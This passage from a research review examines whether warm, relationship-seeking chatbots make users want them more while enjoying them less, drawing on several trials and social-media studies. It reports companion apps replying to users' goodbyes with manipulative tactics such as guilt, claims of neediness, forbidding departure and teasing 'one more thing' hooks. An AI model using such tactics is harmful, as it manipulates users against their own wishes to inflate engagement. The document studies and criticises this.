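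People whose chatbot remembered them found it no more engaging, likeable or helpful than other people found theirs, although 83.6% of them noticed that it was personalised. The warm versions seemed more personalised than the cold ones, even when they remembered nothing.

### Liking: a lead that shrank

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones.

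Over the 19 steps from the first session to the last, those slopes add up to a 3.2-point fall in enjoyment of the warm chatbot and a 3.6-point rise for the cold one. More than half of the narrowing therefore came from people growing fonder of the cold chatbot. The fall for the warm one was real but small, far smaller than Anna's fall from 80 to 50. The size of the early lead is a little uncertain, because the average lead over the month was 5.4 points, whereas a steady fall from 11 to 4 would average about 7.5.

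A more mundane explanation for the narrowing is that people changed how they used the scale. Each participant used only one version, and someone who talks to a cold chatbot every day may come to judge it by the standards of cold chatbots. The stable comparison between warm and cold chatbots on helpfulness doesn't rule this out, because participants rated the two about equally helpful, so there was no gap to narrow.

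The mood reports are a better check, and they are the closest thing in the trial to a measure of experienced utility. Participants felt 2.9 points more positive after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, adjusting for their mood beforehand. For the warm versions, mood after a conversation fell by 0.12 points per session, or a little over 2 points in total. For the cold versions, the decline was too small to distinguish from zero. The pleasure of talking to the warm chatbot therefore probably did fade somewhat, regardless of any change in how people used the rating scale.

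Kirk and colleagues conclude that early ratings overstate how much people will later approve of relationship-seeking AI. The warm version's lead over the cold version was almost three times as large after one conversation as after twenty. Developers commonly train chatbots on such early ratings.

Emotional conversations followed a similar course. At first people rated them 2.7 points more engaging than conversations about policy, but this lead shrank by 0.22 points per session. If the decline was steady, emotional conversations were about 1.5 points less engaging by the end. Their helpfulness ratings fell even faster.

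### Wanting: sadness, reliance and plans for more

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment in four main ways, and the warm versions scored higher than the cold ones on all of them.

| Measure | What participants reported | Lead of warm over cold versions (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | sadness when conversations ended | 6.04 |
| Perceived understanding | feeling connected and understood | 10.34 |
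| Reliance | wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, and using its advice or information | 2.71 |
| Self-disclosure | feeling comfortable sharing personal information | 2.47 |

Separation distress, the trial's proxy for wanting, rose by an average of 1.92 points a week among all participants, including those with a cold chatbot. It rose faster at higher levels of warmth. The gap between the warm and cold groups widened by roughly 0.9 points a week.

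Perceived understanding fell instead, by 1.70 points a week overall and faster with the warm versions. People with a warm chatbot still felt better understood than people with a cold one, but the gap narrowed over the weeks. Kirk and colleagues say this decline distinguishes the pattern from a long marriage.

At the start and end of the month, participants said how likely they were to seek companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in future. Those with a warm version scored 5.83 points higher than those with a cold one, after adjusting for their first answers. A single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect a month later. Participants who felt sadder when conversations ended tended to express more interest in future AI companionship.

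The topic had an even larger effect on these intentions. People who talked about emotional matters scored 7.37 points higher than people who discussed policy, although they had found their conversations no more engaging on average. In some ways this separates wanting from liking more clearly than the comparison between the warm and cold versions does. The result is still ambiguous, because the emotional group was not reliably sadder when conversations ended, and a month of practice may simply have taught people that a chatbot can be used for emotional support.

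People who were lonelier or had fewer social ties before the trial showed a similar split. They found the chatbot less engaging than other participants did, but ended the month more interested in AI companionship. Relief from distress could explain this just as well as incentive sensitisation, because a lonely person may need company more and still be harder to please.

### Saying goodbye

Questionnaire answers require no sacrifice, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. The pay was fixed, so anyone who stayed to say goodbye gave up their own time.

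Of those who had talked to the chatbot for a month, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had talked to it once. People who said goodbye had also reported much more separation distress than those who left immediately, averaging 65.6 against 35.9. These ratings therefore had some connection to how people behaved.

The test was less successful at telling the warm versions from the cold ones. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth but also frequent with the coldest version, and the overall difference between warm and cold was not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious about how such a formal chatbot would respond to a farewell. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions.

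A goodbye is also an odd measure of wanting. Someone who stays a few minutes to say goodbye may be polite, fond of the chatbot or looking for closure. A cue-triggered urge would be more likely to make someone try to come back the next day, which participants couldn't do.

### The dose with the strongest effect

Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked near λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. With addictive drugs, by contrast, larger doses tend to produce stronger dependence.

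The true peak could lie some way to either side of 0.5, because the researchers tested only five doses and fitted a smooth curve through them. The nearest other doses were 0 and 1.

To place commercial chatbots on this scale, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, scored the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). The median model released in 2025 scored about the same as the trial's chatbot at λ = 0.27, about halfway between the unsteered model and the dose with the strongest effects.

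This comparison is rough. The prompts came from the test set for the steering vector, and each model answered each one only once. A model that is friendly in one reply may behave differently over a month of conversations, especially if a company has given it a character to play. The ratings also stop at 2025, and companies can change a chatbot's manner with every release.

### Health after a month

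To test whether the conversations had lasting benefits for participants, Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into two scores. *Emotional health* covered depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and *social health* covered loneliness and social connection.

The trial found no benefit from warmth. After four weeks, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.02 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.05 in social health, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically vary.) The confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.10 to 0.06, so the trial could have missed a very small effect but probably not a large one.

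The topic made a small difference: people who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. Comparison with the single-conversation study suggests that the policy conversations helped, rather than that the emotional ones did harm. People who talked about their feelings for a month were about as well as people who had done so once, while people who discussed policy for a month were 0.16 standard deviations better off than people who had discussed it once. However, the groups in this second comparison were not randomly assigned, and it isn't obvious why debating UK policy with a chatbot should improve anyone's emotional health. Kirk and colleagues call the result an opportunity cost. On this view, the danger of emotional conversations is mainly that they take up time people could have spent on something better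 for them.

### Four profiles and the number needed to harm

Average trends can hide what happens to individuals. Liking might fall in one half of a group and wanting rise in the other half, without both happening to anyone. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two slopes for each participant. The slope for liking came from the daily ratings of engagingness and likeability, and the slope for wanting came from the weekly reports of sadness. They then sorted people into the four paths according to whether each slope was positive or negative:

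- 44.8% showed aligned engagement, with both rising.
- 19.1% showed aligned disengagement, with both falling.
- 12.7% showed decoupled satiation, with liking rising and wanting falling.
- 23.4% showed decoupled dependency, with wanting rising and liking falling.

In 23.4% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern called decoupled dependency that would signal a problem. Overall, wanting rose in 68.2% of participants (44.8 + 23.4) and liking fell in 42.5% (19.1 + 23.4). If these changes were unrelated, about 29% of participants (0.682 × 0.425) would show decoupled dependency. The actual figure was lower, so wanting and liking tended to move together, as they usually do.

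The more informative question is whether warmth made the pattern more common. Kirk and colleagues express the answer as a *number needed to harm*, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be harmed:

NNH = 1 / (risk among the exposed − risk among the unexposed)

The share of people showing decoupled dependency was 5 percentage points higher with warm versions than with cold ones, or one additional person in every 20. The researchers also report odds ratios, which can be combined with this difference to estimate the share in each group.

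| Comparison | Number needed to harm | Odds ratio | Approximate shares showing decoupled dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm rather than cold chatbot | 20 | 1.32 | 26% and 21% |
| Emotional topics rather than policy | 28 | 1.22 | 25% and 22% |
| Warm chatbot with emotional topics rather than cold chatbot with policy | 12 | 1.63 | 26% and 18% |

The last comparison is the closest to real companion use. About one in four people who discussed their feelings with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, compared with about one in six who discussed policy with a cold one.

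The word "harm" is misleading here, because it refers to a pair of slopes. About 18% of people who debated UK policy with a deliberately unfriendly chatbot received the same label, and it's hard to believe that so many of them were becoming dependent on it. Much of this background rate is probably noise. The difference between the groups is better evidence, since noise should affect both about equally. But the statistical tests were designed to detect only increases. Testing for decreases as well would roughly double the p-values, raising the one for emotional topics from 0.037 to about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

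Kirk and colleagues also compared the sizes of the slopes as well as their directions. Wanting outpaced liking by more in the companion-like conditions than in the others, with differences of 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations. This moderate effect makes it unlikely that the result depends only on people whose slopes were close to zero. But the two slopes can differ widely even when a person's wanting and liking are both rising, so the comparison doesn't show how many people lost much of their enjoyment.

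### Sadness as a measure of wanting

The case for decoupling depends heavily on one weekly question about sadness. Kirk and colleagues introduce sadness at an ending as a sign of attachment, which is reasonable. It is a less convincing sign of *wanting* in the sense of a pull towards a reward. Viewers are often sad when a good television series ends, but most feel no compulsion to watch it again, and their sadness may even reflect how much they liked it.

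The timing of the rise in separation distress adds to this doubt. Kirk and colleagues report that it came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations. Suppose someone rates their sadness at 40 in each of the first three weeks and at 46.4 in the fourth. A straight line fitted to these four ratings rises by 1.92 points a week, the same as the trial's average, although the ratings didn't change until the last week. A gradual build-up of wanting and a sudden reaction to losing the chatbot could therefore produce the same slope.

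This affects the individual profiles too. The researchers estimated each person's slope as

slopeᵢ = β₁ + u₁ᵢ

where β₁ is the average slope for everyone and u₁ᵢ is person i's departure from it. Models of this kind pull individual estimates towards the average, and they do so more strongly when there is little information about each person. Here there were four answers at most. Since the average was rising, someone whose own sadness stayed flat would normally come out with a slightly positive slope, and would count as wanting the chatbot more.

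None of this explains why sadness was higher and rose faster with the warm versions, because everyone faced the same ending and received the same pay. The warm versions made people more attached, but it is uncertain whether that attachment would have led them to keep using the chatbot against their own wishes.

The trial could not settle that question, because participants used the chatbot when the researchers asked them to. They couldn't open it at midnight or stop for a week and then return. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people who aren't paid might behave differently, and they wonder in particular whether ordinary users would stay with the colder versions long enough to grow fond of them. Five to ten minutes on weekdays is also light use compared with that of the heaviest companion users. In another task, participants discussed each week how willing they were to continue with the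 study, but the researchers are saving those results for a separate paper.

Wanting and liking were changing in different directions, but people still rated the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones at the twentieth session. If they had chosen a warm version over a cold one that day, they would still have been choosing the one they enjoyed more. They did not rate what they would otherwise have done with the time, such as sleeping or calling a friend.

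Kirk and colleagues are cautious about calling this addiction. They found no outright damage to health, and they studied the general population over a limited time, so their results may not apply to people in a mental health crisis. Heavy users of AI did show signs of greater attachment, scoring 11.4 points higher on separation distress and 19.9 points higher on interest in future companionship than people who had rarely or never used AI. But these differences appeared with every version of the chatbot. In 104 tests, the researchers found no reliable sign that any group was especially sensitive to the combination of warmth and emotional talk.

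### Related work in 2026

Kirk and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 1 December 2025 and later revised it. No journal version, published reply or direct replication seems to have appeared in 2026, so the main result still comes from one trial with one model.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is a related paper about how such chatbots affect users' other relationships. In one of its five studies, people sought advice from a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, while a control group used no AI. Effects on other relationships could matter a great deal for wanting, because if a flattering chatbot makes conversations with friends seem like hard work, its users might turn to it more often without enjoying it more, as Becker and Murphy's model would predict.

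Other work gives less reason to speak of dependence. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that the bonds can be meaningful but conclude that the studies do not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

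*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships with others. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved *more* habit-forming than the companion. This study was much smaller than the four-week trial, and forming a habit is not the same as wanting something without enjoying it. But it compared a chatbot with a different activity. Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots only with other chatbots in the four-week trial, so they could not tell how much of the growing sadness would have followed a month of any pleasant daily activity.

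## Experiments on time spent, leaving and stopping

Participants in the four-week trial could not choose when or how much to use their chatbot. Other researchers let people choose whether to stay after saying goodbye or how long to chat each day, and one team checked whether people carried on after the payments ended. These choices are better evidence of wanting than how sad people say they feel, but most of these researchers measured liking indirectly or not at all.

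### Replies to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how often companion apps try to keep users talking when they say goodbye, and whether it works. For example, a user might type that she is going to bed, and the app might answer that it has one more thing to tell her.

They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. They searched for 60 common parting phrases and found one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing app. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, appearing in over 50% of some of the longest. An app that intervenes when users say goodbye will therefore reach its most engaged users most often.

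The researchers then collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the app before the goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, did, which lowers the overall figure to 31%.

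These replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for such replies or the models picked them up in training. On some apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a melodramatic character may beg the user to stay simply because that suits the role.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a GPT-4 chatbot that imitated a companion app. They then told each person to send a goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six replies at random. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They didn't know in advance that they would receive a small bonus for any extra time.

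The table combines results from three of the studies. The data on intentions to quit come from a separate group of 1,137 people, who only read the exchange and imagined using the app.

| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time in the chat afterwards (seconds) | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
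| hints at one more thing to say | 15.5% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 13.4% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| says it needs the user | 21.1% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| ignores the goodbye | 3.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

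All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than a neutral goodbye did. The largest increase De Freitas and colleagues report, up to 14 times, is in the number of messages people sent after the hint. People sent an average of 0.23 messages after a neutral goodbye and 3.37 more than that after the hint. The multiple is so large partly because hardly anyone writes back after a neutral goodbye. The hint kept people in the chat 82 seconds longer.

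The researchers told participants to say goodbye, so the experiment doesn't directly test what happens when a person has decided to go. Someone with nowhere to be loses little by staying another minute. But many participants did seem to be trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, 50 for each tactic, and in 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they were going. In 42.8%, the participant replied courteously, and some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later.

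### Curiosity, anger and enjoyment

De Freitas and colleagues used *mediation analysis* to work out why people stayed. This method divides the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through some measured feeling and a part that doesn't. In its simplest form it uses two equations:

M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + e₂

- X is 1 for people who received the manipulative reply and 0 for people who received the neutral one.
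- M is the feeling, such as curiosity, on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Y is how long the person stayed, in seconds.
- a is the number of points by which the reply raises the feeling.
- b is the number of extra seconds that go with each point of the feeling, among people who received the same reply.
- c′ is the effect of the reply that doesn't pass through the feeling.
- i₁ and i₂ are baselines, and e₁ and e₂ are whatever the equations leave unexplained.

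The effect through the feeling is a × b, and the total effect is c′ + ab. If a or b is zero, none of the effect occurs through the feeling.

A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the hint with a neutral goodbye. After a 15-minute chat, average curiosity was 67.7 with the hint and 52.5 without it, so a was about 15. The effect through curiosity was 6.2 seconds, which implies that b was about 0.41 seconds per point. Expected enjoyment was 56.8 with the hint and 57.7 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The effect through enjoyment was −0.31 seconds, which implies a b of about 0.36, nearly as high as curiosity's. People who expected more enjoyment may therefore have stayed longer whichever reply they received, but the hint didn't make them expect more.

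The hint kept people in the chat longer but did not raise the pleasure they expected from it. This follows from the random assignment, without any mediation analysis. In Kahneman's terms, the hint increased the decision utility of staying but did not change its predicted utility.

It is harder to show that curiosity was the reason, because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not curiosity. Talkative people may be more curious and also stay longer, which would make b positive even if curiosity had no influence. Participants also rated their curiosity after the chat, so someone who had stayed for two minutes might conclude that they must have been curious.

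The effect through curiosity was also small. In the earlier experiment, the same hint after the same 15 minutes of chat kept people for an extra 82 seconds. If the total was similar this time, curiosity accounted for less than a tenth of it. Its true share could be larger, because people who were curious also tended to expect enjoyment (r = 0.74), which makes their effects hard to separate. Some of the rest may come from the ordinary habit of asking what someone means when they say they have one more thing to tell you.

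Anger, by contrast, was associated with more messages and more words for all five tactics, but not with more time, which suggests that people were quickly sending short complaints. One person asked the chatbot whether it was threatening them. A company that counts messages would record these complaints as engagement.

The researchers asked people only whether it *would be* fun to continue, not how much they enjoyed the extra minute. Someone could have stayed out of curiosity and then enjoyed what Jessie said. The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot can keep people in a conversation without making them expect more pleasure, but they don't show how much pleasure people got.

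### From one evening to several months

No single session can show compulsive use. If the hint kept Anna chatting for an extra 82 seconds every night, that would add up to 41 minutes over a month. The total would probably be lower, because she would learn that the "one more thing" is rarely worth hearing. De Freitas and colleagues found the hint equally effective after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, but that finding is a poor guide to how someone will respond after two months.

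Whether Anna opens the app again the next day matters more, and a clingy goodbye might make that less likely. People who imagined using the app were much more inclined to quit when it forbade them to leave (74 out of 100) or said it needed them (70) than when it said a neutral goodbye (46). People found all five tactics more manipulative than the neutral reply. Yet the hint, which held people longest, had no detectable effect on their intention to quit, so a company that tested all five and kept whichever worked best would probably settle on it.

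These intentions come from people who read two lines of dialogue with a fictional app. A user who already loves the character might find its jealousy flattering or put up with it, as people sometimes do in relationships. To find out, researchers would have to randomise how the app replies when regular users say goodbye, count how many return in the following weeks, and ask them how much they enjoyed the conversations.

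### Time chosen over four weeks

In a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants had to spend at least five minutes a day with it but could choose to spend more. They exchanged over 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

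The researchers randomly assigned two features of the conversations:

- the mode, which was text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice
- the topic, which was personal, non-personal or left open.

Combining them gives nine groups. The researchers compared the groups on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which is close to compulsive use.

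The first version of the paper reported some differences between the groups, but the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of either mode or topic. So the randomised part of the trial gives no evidence that an engaging voice or personal conversation makes people more dependent within a month. Kirk and colleagues found more attachment with a warmer chatbot, but they changed the chatbot's personality, which may matter more than its voice.

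The result that received most attention was that participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier and to report more emotional dependence and problematic use. The experiment didn't assign them to spend longer, so the cause could run in either direction. If lonely people chose to chat for 20 minutes a day and everyone else for 5, the heavy users would be lonelier at the end of the month even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would help, but it wouldn't account for events during the month, such as a break-up that makes someone both lonelier and keener to chat. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang warns against concluding that more use necessarily harms people. The associations were also weak.

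Researchers could settle the direction of causation between chatbot use and loneliness by randomising the amount of use. They could do this without forcing anyone, by sending daily reminders to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Suppose the reminders raise average use from 5 minutes a day to 15, and the reminded group ends the month 2 points lonelier than the other group. The estimated effect is then 2/10, or 0.2 points of loneliness for each extra daily minute. This estimate is valid only if the reminders don't affect loneliness in some other way, for instance by making people feel that somebody is thinking of them.

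The correlation had the opposite sign in an earlier trial by De Freitas and colleagues, in which participants talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that those who sent more messages had a larger fall in loneliness. That result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046) and came from an exploratory analysis. It also has the same weakness as the correlation in the OpenAI and MIT trial, since people who found the chats comforting may have written more.

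In that trial, 23% of the people assigned to the companion didn't finish the week, compared with 14% of the control group. Dropping out is also a choice, so the higher rate is some evidence against compulsion. It also biases the remaining sample somewhat in the companion's favor, because people who disliked the companion had more reason to leave. The researchers tried to correct for the difference in dropout by matching the remaining people in the two groups on demographics.

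None of the four main outcomes in the OpenAI and MIT trial measured enjoyment, so they can't show whether the more dependent users still liked talking to the chatbot.

### After the payments ended

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes the 21-day comparison between an AI companion and word games. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword from the *New York Times*. The researchers paid both groups the same and checked their screenshots to confirm they took part.

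Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. By then nobody was paying them to continue, so their behaviour was a fairer test of wanting than their behaviour during the trial.

| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on for at least a few days | 14 of 65 (22%) | 40 of 65 (62%) |
| Still going after four weeks | 6 of 65 (9%) | 26 of 65 (40%) |

After three weeks of daily practice with Replika, 9% of people were still using it, so most had little desire to continue. Researchers might have worried about that 9% if they had studied only Replika, but more than four times as many people were still playing the word games.

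The games were hard to match because they offer a new puzzle every day and many people enjoy comparing results with friends. The comparison also doesn't measure compulsion, since someone may gladly do a crossword at breakfast for years, while one of the six remaining Replika users could be losing sleep.

The participants had also signed up for a paid study, whereas most people who install a companion app go looking for one. If incentive-sensitisation theory applies to chatbots, only some users will be susceptible. If 2% are, a group of 65 has about a 27% chance (0.98⁶⁵) of containing no susceptible people. Guingrich and Graziano's result is therefore strong evidence that Replika doesn't cause compulsive use in the typical person within three weeks, but only weak evidence about the rare person who might end up like Anna.

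After one week and after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than the games group did (about 1.9 compared with 1.5 on a five-point scale). The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Talking to Replika may have increased people's desire for company without satisfying it, or it may just have brought the subject to mind. The questions were about company in general, so a high score doesn't mean that people wanted more of Replika.

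Two trials that Guingrich and Graziano summarise also suggest that ordinary participants do not become addicted. Croes and Antheunis (2021) had 118 people talk to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Over time, the participants found it less appealing and told it less about themselves. Mitsuku was much less capable than current chatbots, so people might lose less interest in a current one. Chandra and colleagues (2025) encouraged 89 people to have personal conversations with a modern chatbot every day for five weeks, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The daily users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

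### Texting a person instead

An evening with a chatbot might be pleasant and still be a poor use of time. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry.

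Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 2% among those who texted a chatbot called Sam, and by the same amount among those who kept a journal. Since journaling did as well as Sam, loneliness more likely fell in both groups because it eased a little as the semester went on, or because any small daily ritual helps, than because of anything specific to the chatbot.

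In UBC's own account of the study, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the study's lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, says the result surprised the team. They had used research on relationships to design Sam as an ideal supportive friend.

Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Better Off Texting Strangers Than Messaging a Chatbot* reports that the students had to send only one message a day but typically exchanged about eight to ten. A company that counted only messages might have judged Sam a success.

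The students could not choose between Sam and a person, so the trial can't show whether they would have picked the one that helped them less. First-year students are also unusual because they are surrounded by strangers who want new friends. Anna has nobody like that to text at 12:40 a.m., and her realistic alternatives to the app may be sleeping or lying awake. But if she used the app in the early evening instead of replying to a colleague, the trial suggests she would be giving up something valuable.

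### Making regular users stop

None of the researchers above had established users give up a chatbot. Experimenters have paid people to deactivate social media accounts, and the same design would suit companion apps. Researchers could use it to find out what evenings are like for a user like Anna without the app.

Researchers could start by asking each regular user for the lowest payment they would accept to go without companion chatbots for four weeks. They would then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the user's price, the user stops and is paid that amount. If it is lower, the user keeps using chatbots and receives nothing. This encourages honest answers because users do best by giving their true price. If Anna's true price is £20 but she asks for £30, she may miss an offer of £25 that she would have been glad to take. If she asks for £10, she may have to stop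 for only £12.

The random draw also lets researchers compare the mood, sleep and cravings of people who valued the app equally at the start, because among users who ask for £20, chance decides who stops and who continues.

A high price alone would not show wanting without liking. If Anna asks for £50 to give up the app for four weeks and is then miserable, the app was probably helping her. If she expected to be miserable but feels fine, she had misjudged how much she needed it, and her price should fall when the researchers ask again. It would be stronger evidence if she correctly predicted that she'd feel better without the app and still asked for £50. Even then, the researchers would have to ask why, because she might want it for another reason, such as practising her Spanish.

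When they ask matters too. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a cue raises the pull of a reward only when the reward is immediately available. Anna might happily give up that night's chat for nothing if asked at lunchtime, but want £5 at midnight, with the phone lit up beside her. The difference between the two prices would roughly measure the pull, although tiredness or a bad evening could also widen it. If she offered at lunchtime to *pay* for software that locked her out at midnight, that would be good evidence that the pull conflicts with what she wants on reflection.

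A break from the chatbot has to last long enough for any early drop in mood to pass. Suppose Anna rates her evenings at 50 with her companion app, at 40 in the first week without it and at 60 by the fourth. Researchers would conclude after one week that the app makes her happier, and after four weeks that it makes her less happy. They would also have to check what she does instead, because if she deletes the app and confides in ChatGPT, she hasn't really stopped.

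A comparison group should give up another daily pleasure, such as word games, because most people miss things they have agreed to go without. The chatbot would deserve special concern only if people missed it more than its effect on their mood could explain.

Stopping abruptly could also hurt people. De Freitas and colleagues note that when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described reactions similar to grief. Researchers would therefore have to let distressed participants go back to the app early. Those participants would probably include the most attached users, so leaving them out of the results would make stopping look easier than it is. Researchers usually avoid this problem by analysing all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, even if they went back after two days.

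## Tests for wanting without liking in social media and games

Some people struggled to stop using social networks and online games long before companion chatbots became popular. Researchers have tested in several ways whether these people want to use them more than they enjoy using them. They have given people questionnaires, timed their reactions to app logos, scanned their brains, had them click a mouse to earn minutes of TikTok, and paid them to leave Facebook. The results conflict. On questionnaires, people with problematic use report much stronger urges but little or no extra enjoyment. In the clicking experiment, self-described TikTok addicts didn't want TikTok measurably more than other people did, but they enjoyed it more.

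Anyone who tests a companion app will have to choose among these methods, so it matters why they disagree.

### Urges and enjoyment on questionnaires

Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, surveyed about 240 young adults, mostly students at Durham University. Four statements measured liking, such as "Using social media makes me happy". Four others measured wanting, such as one about a strong desire to check social media on seeing one's phone. Participants also reported how long they spent on social media, how often they checked it, and whether it caused problems such as failed attempts to cut down.

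Wanting was strongly correlated with problematic use (r = 0.63), while liking was uncorrelated with it (r = −0.04). The two were only weakly correlated with each other (r = 0.22). These results are roughly what incentive-sensitisation theory predicts.

However, the correlation with wanting is partly due to overlap between the questions. One wanting statement describes a strong urge to check social media on waking, and one problem statement describes a growing urge to use more sites or spend more time on them. Anyone who agrees with the first will tend to agree with the second, because both are about urges. The liking statements don't overlap with the problem statements in this way.

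In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, Wadsley and Ihssen (2022) repeated their comparison with 411 people aged 18 to 30 and a different scale for problematic use. They calculated how much of the variation between people they could predict from liking alone, and how much more by adding wanting.

| | Liking alone, 2021 | Added by wanting, 2021 | Liking alone, 2022 | Added by wanting, 2022 |
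|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic use | 0.1% | 43.4% | 5.4% | 12.4% |
| Frequency of checking | 0.9% | 32.5% | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| Time spent | 1.8% | 10.9% | 5.3% | 2.1% |

Wanting still predicted problematic use better than liking did, but its contribution fell by more than two thirds. The new scale may not fully explain the drop, because the two samples also differed. Liking contributed more than before, and people who enjoyed social media more tended to report more problems with it.

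In the second survey (bottom row), wanting was a much better predictor of how often people checked than of how long they stayed, while liking predicted both about equally well. If companion apps are similar, how often Anna opens the app each day may be a better sign of wanting than how long she spends in it.

### Reactions to logos

In Wadsley and Ihssen's first survey, people who said that social media logos made them want to check their accounts also reported more problematic use (r = 0.44). In the second, the researchers also showed people the logos of an app store and a television service, and subtracted the reactions to these from the reactions to the social media logos. The correlation with problematic use fell to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Some people apparently report an urge to check almost anything. A researcher who asks Anna how much a companion app's notifications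 tempt her should therefore ask about her banking app's notifications too.

Wadsley and Ihssen also tested for an attraction to social media that people might not report. Participants saw a picture of a hand holding a phone with a logo on its screen. They pressed one key to make the picture grow, as if they were moving towards it, and another to make it shrink, as if they were moving away. They took 666 milliseconds on average to approach a social media logo and 784 to approach the logo of an ordinary app, such as Maps or Weather. They were slightly slower to move away from social media logos than from ordinary ones.

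This bias towards social media was strong across the whole sample, but it explained less than 2% of the variation in how often people checked and had no detectable relationship with problematic use. An automatic pull towards a logo may be normal in people who use these apps every day.

Almost 30% of participants in this survey believed they were addicted to social media, but only 6.2% reached the scale's threshold for addiction. This matters for the later experiments because a group of self-described addicts may consist mostly of people a clinician would not diagnose.

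### Willpower in imagined scenes

When asked about wanting, people may also report what they want on reflection and leave out the urge they feel. File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, therefore measured wanting as the willpower people thought they would need to resist.

The researchers recruited 749 Hungarian adults and asked about four kinds of substance, including alcohol and nicotine, and ten behaviours, including gambling, gaming, social media and work. For each one they said they had overdone in the past year, participants imagined a relevant scene, such as sitting in front of their favourite drink. They then rated how good they would feel before, during and after, and how much willpower they would need to keep from starting, to stop partway, and to abstain for the next 24 hours.

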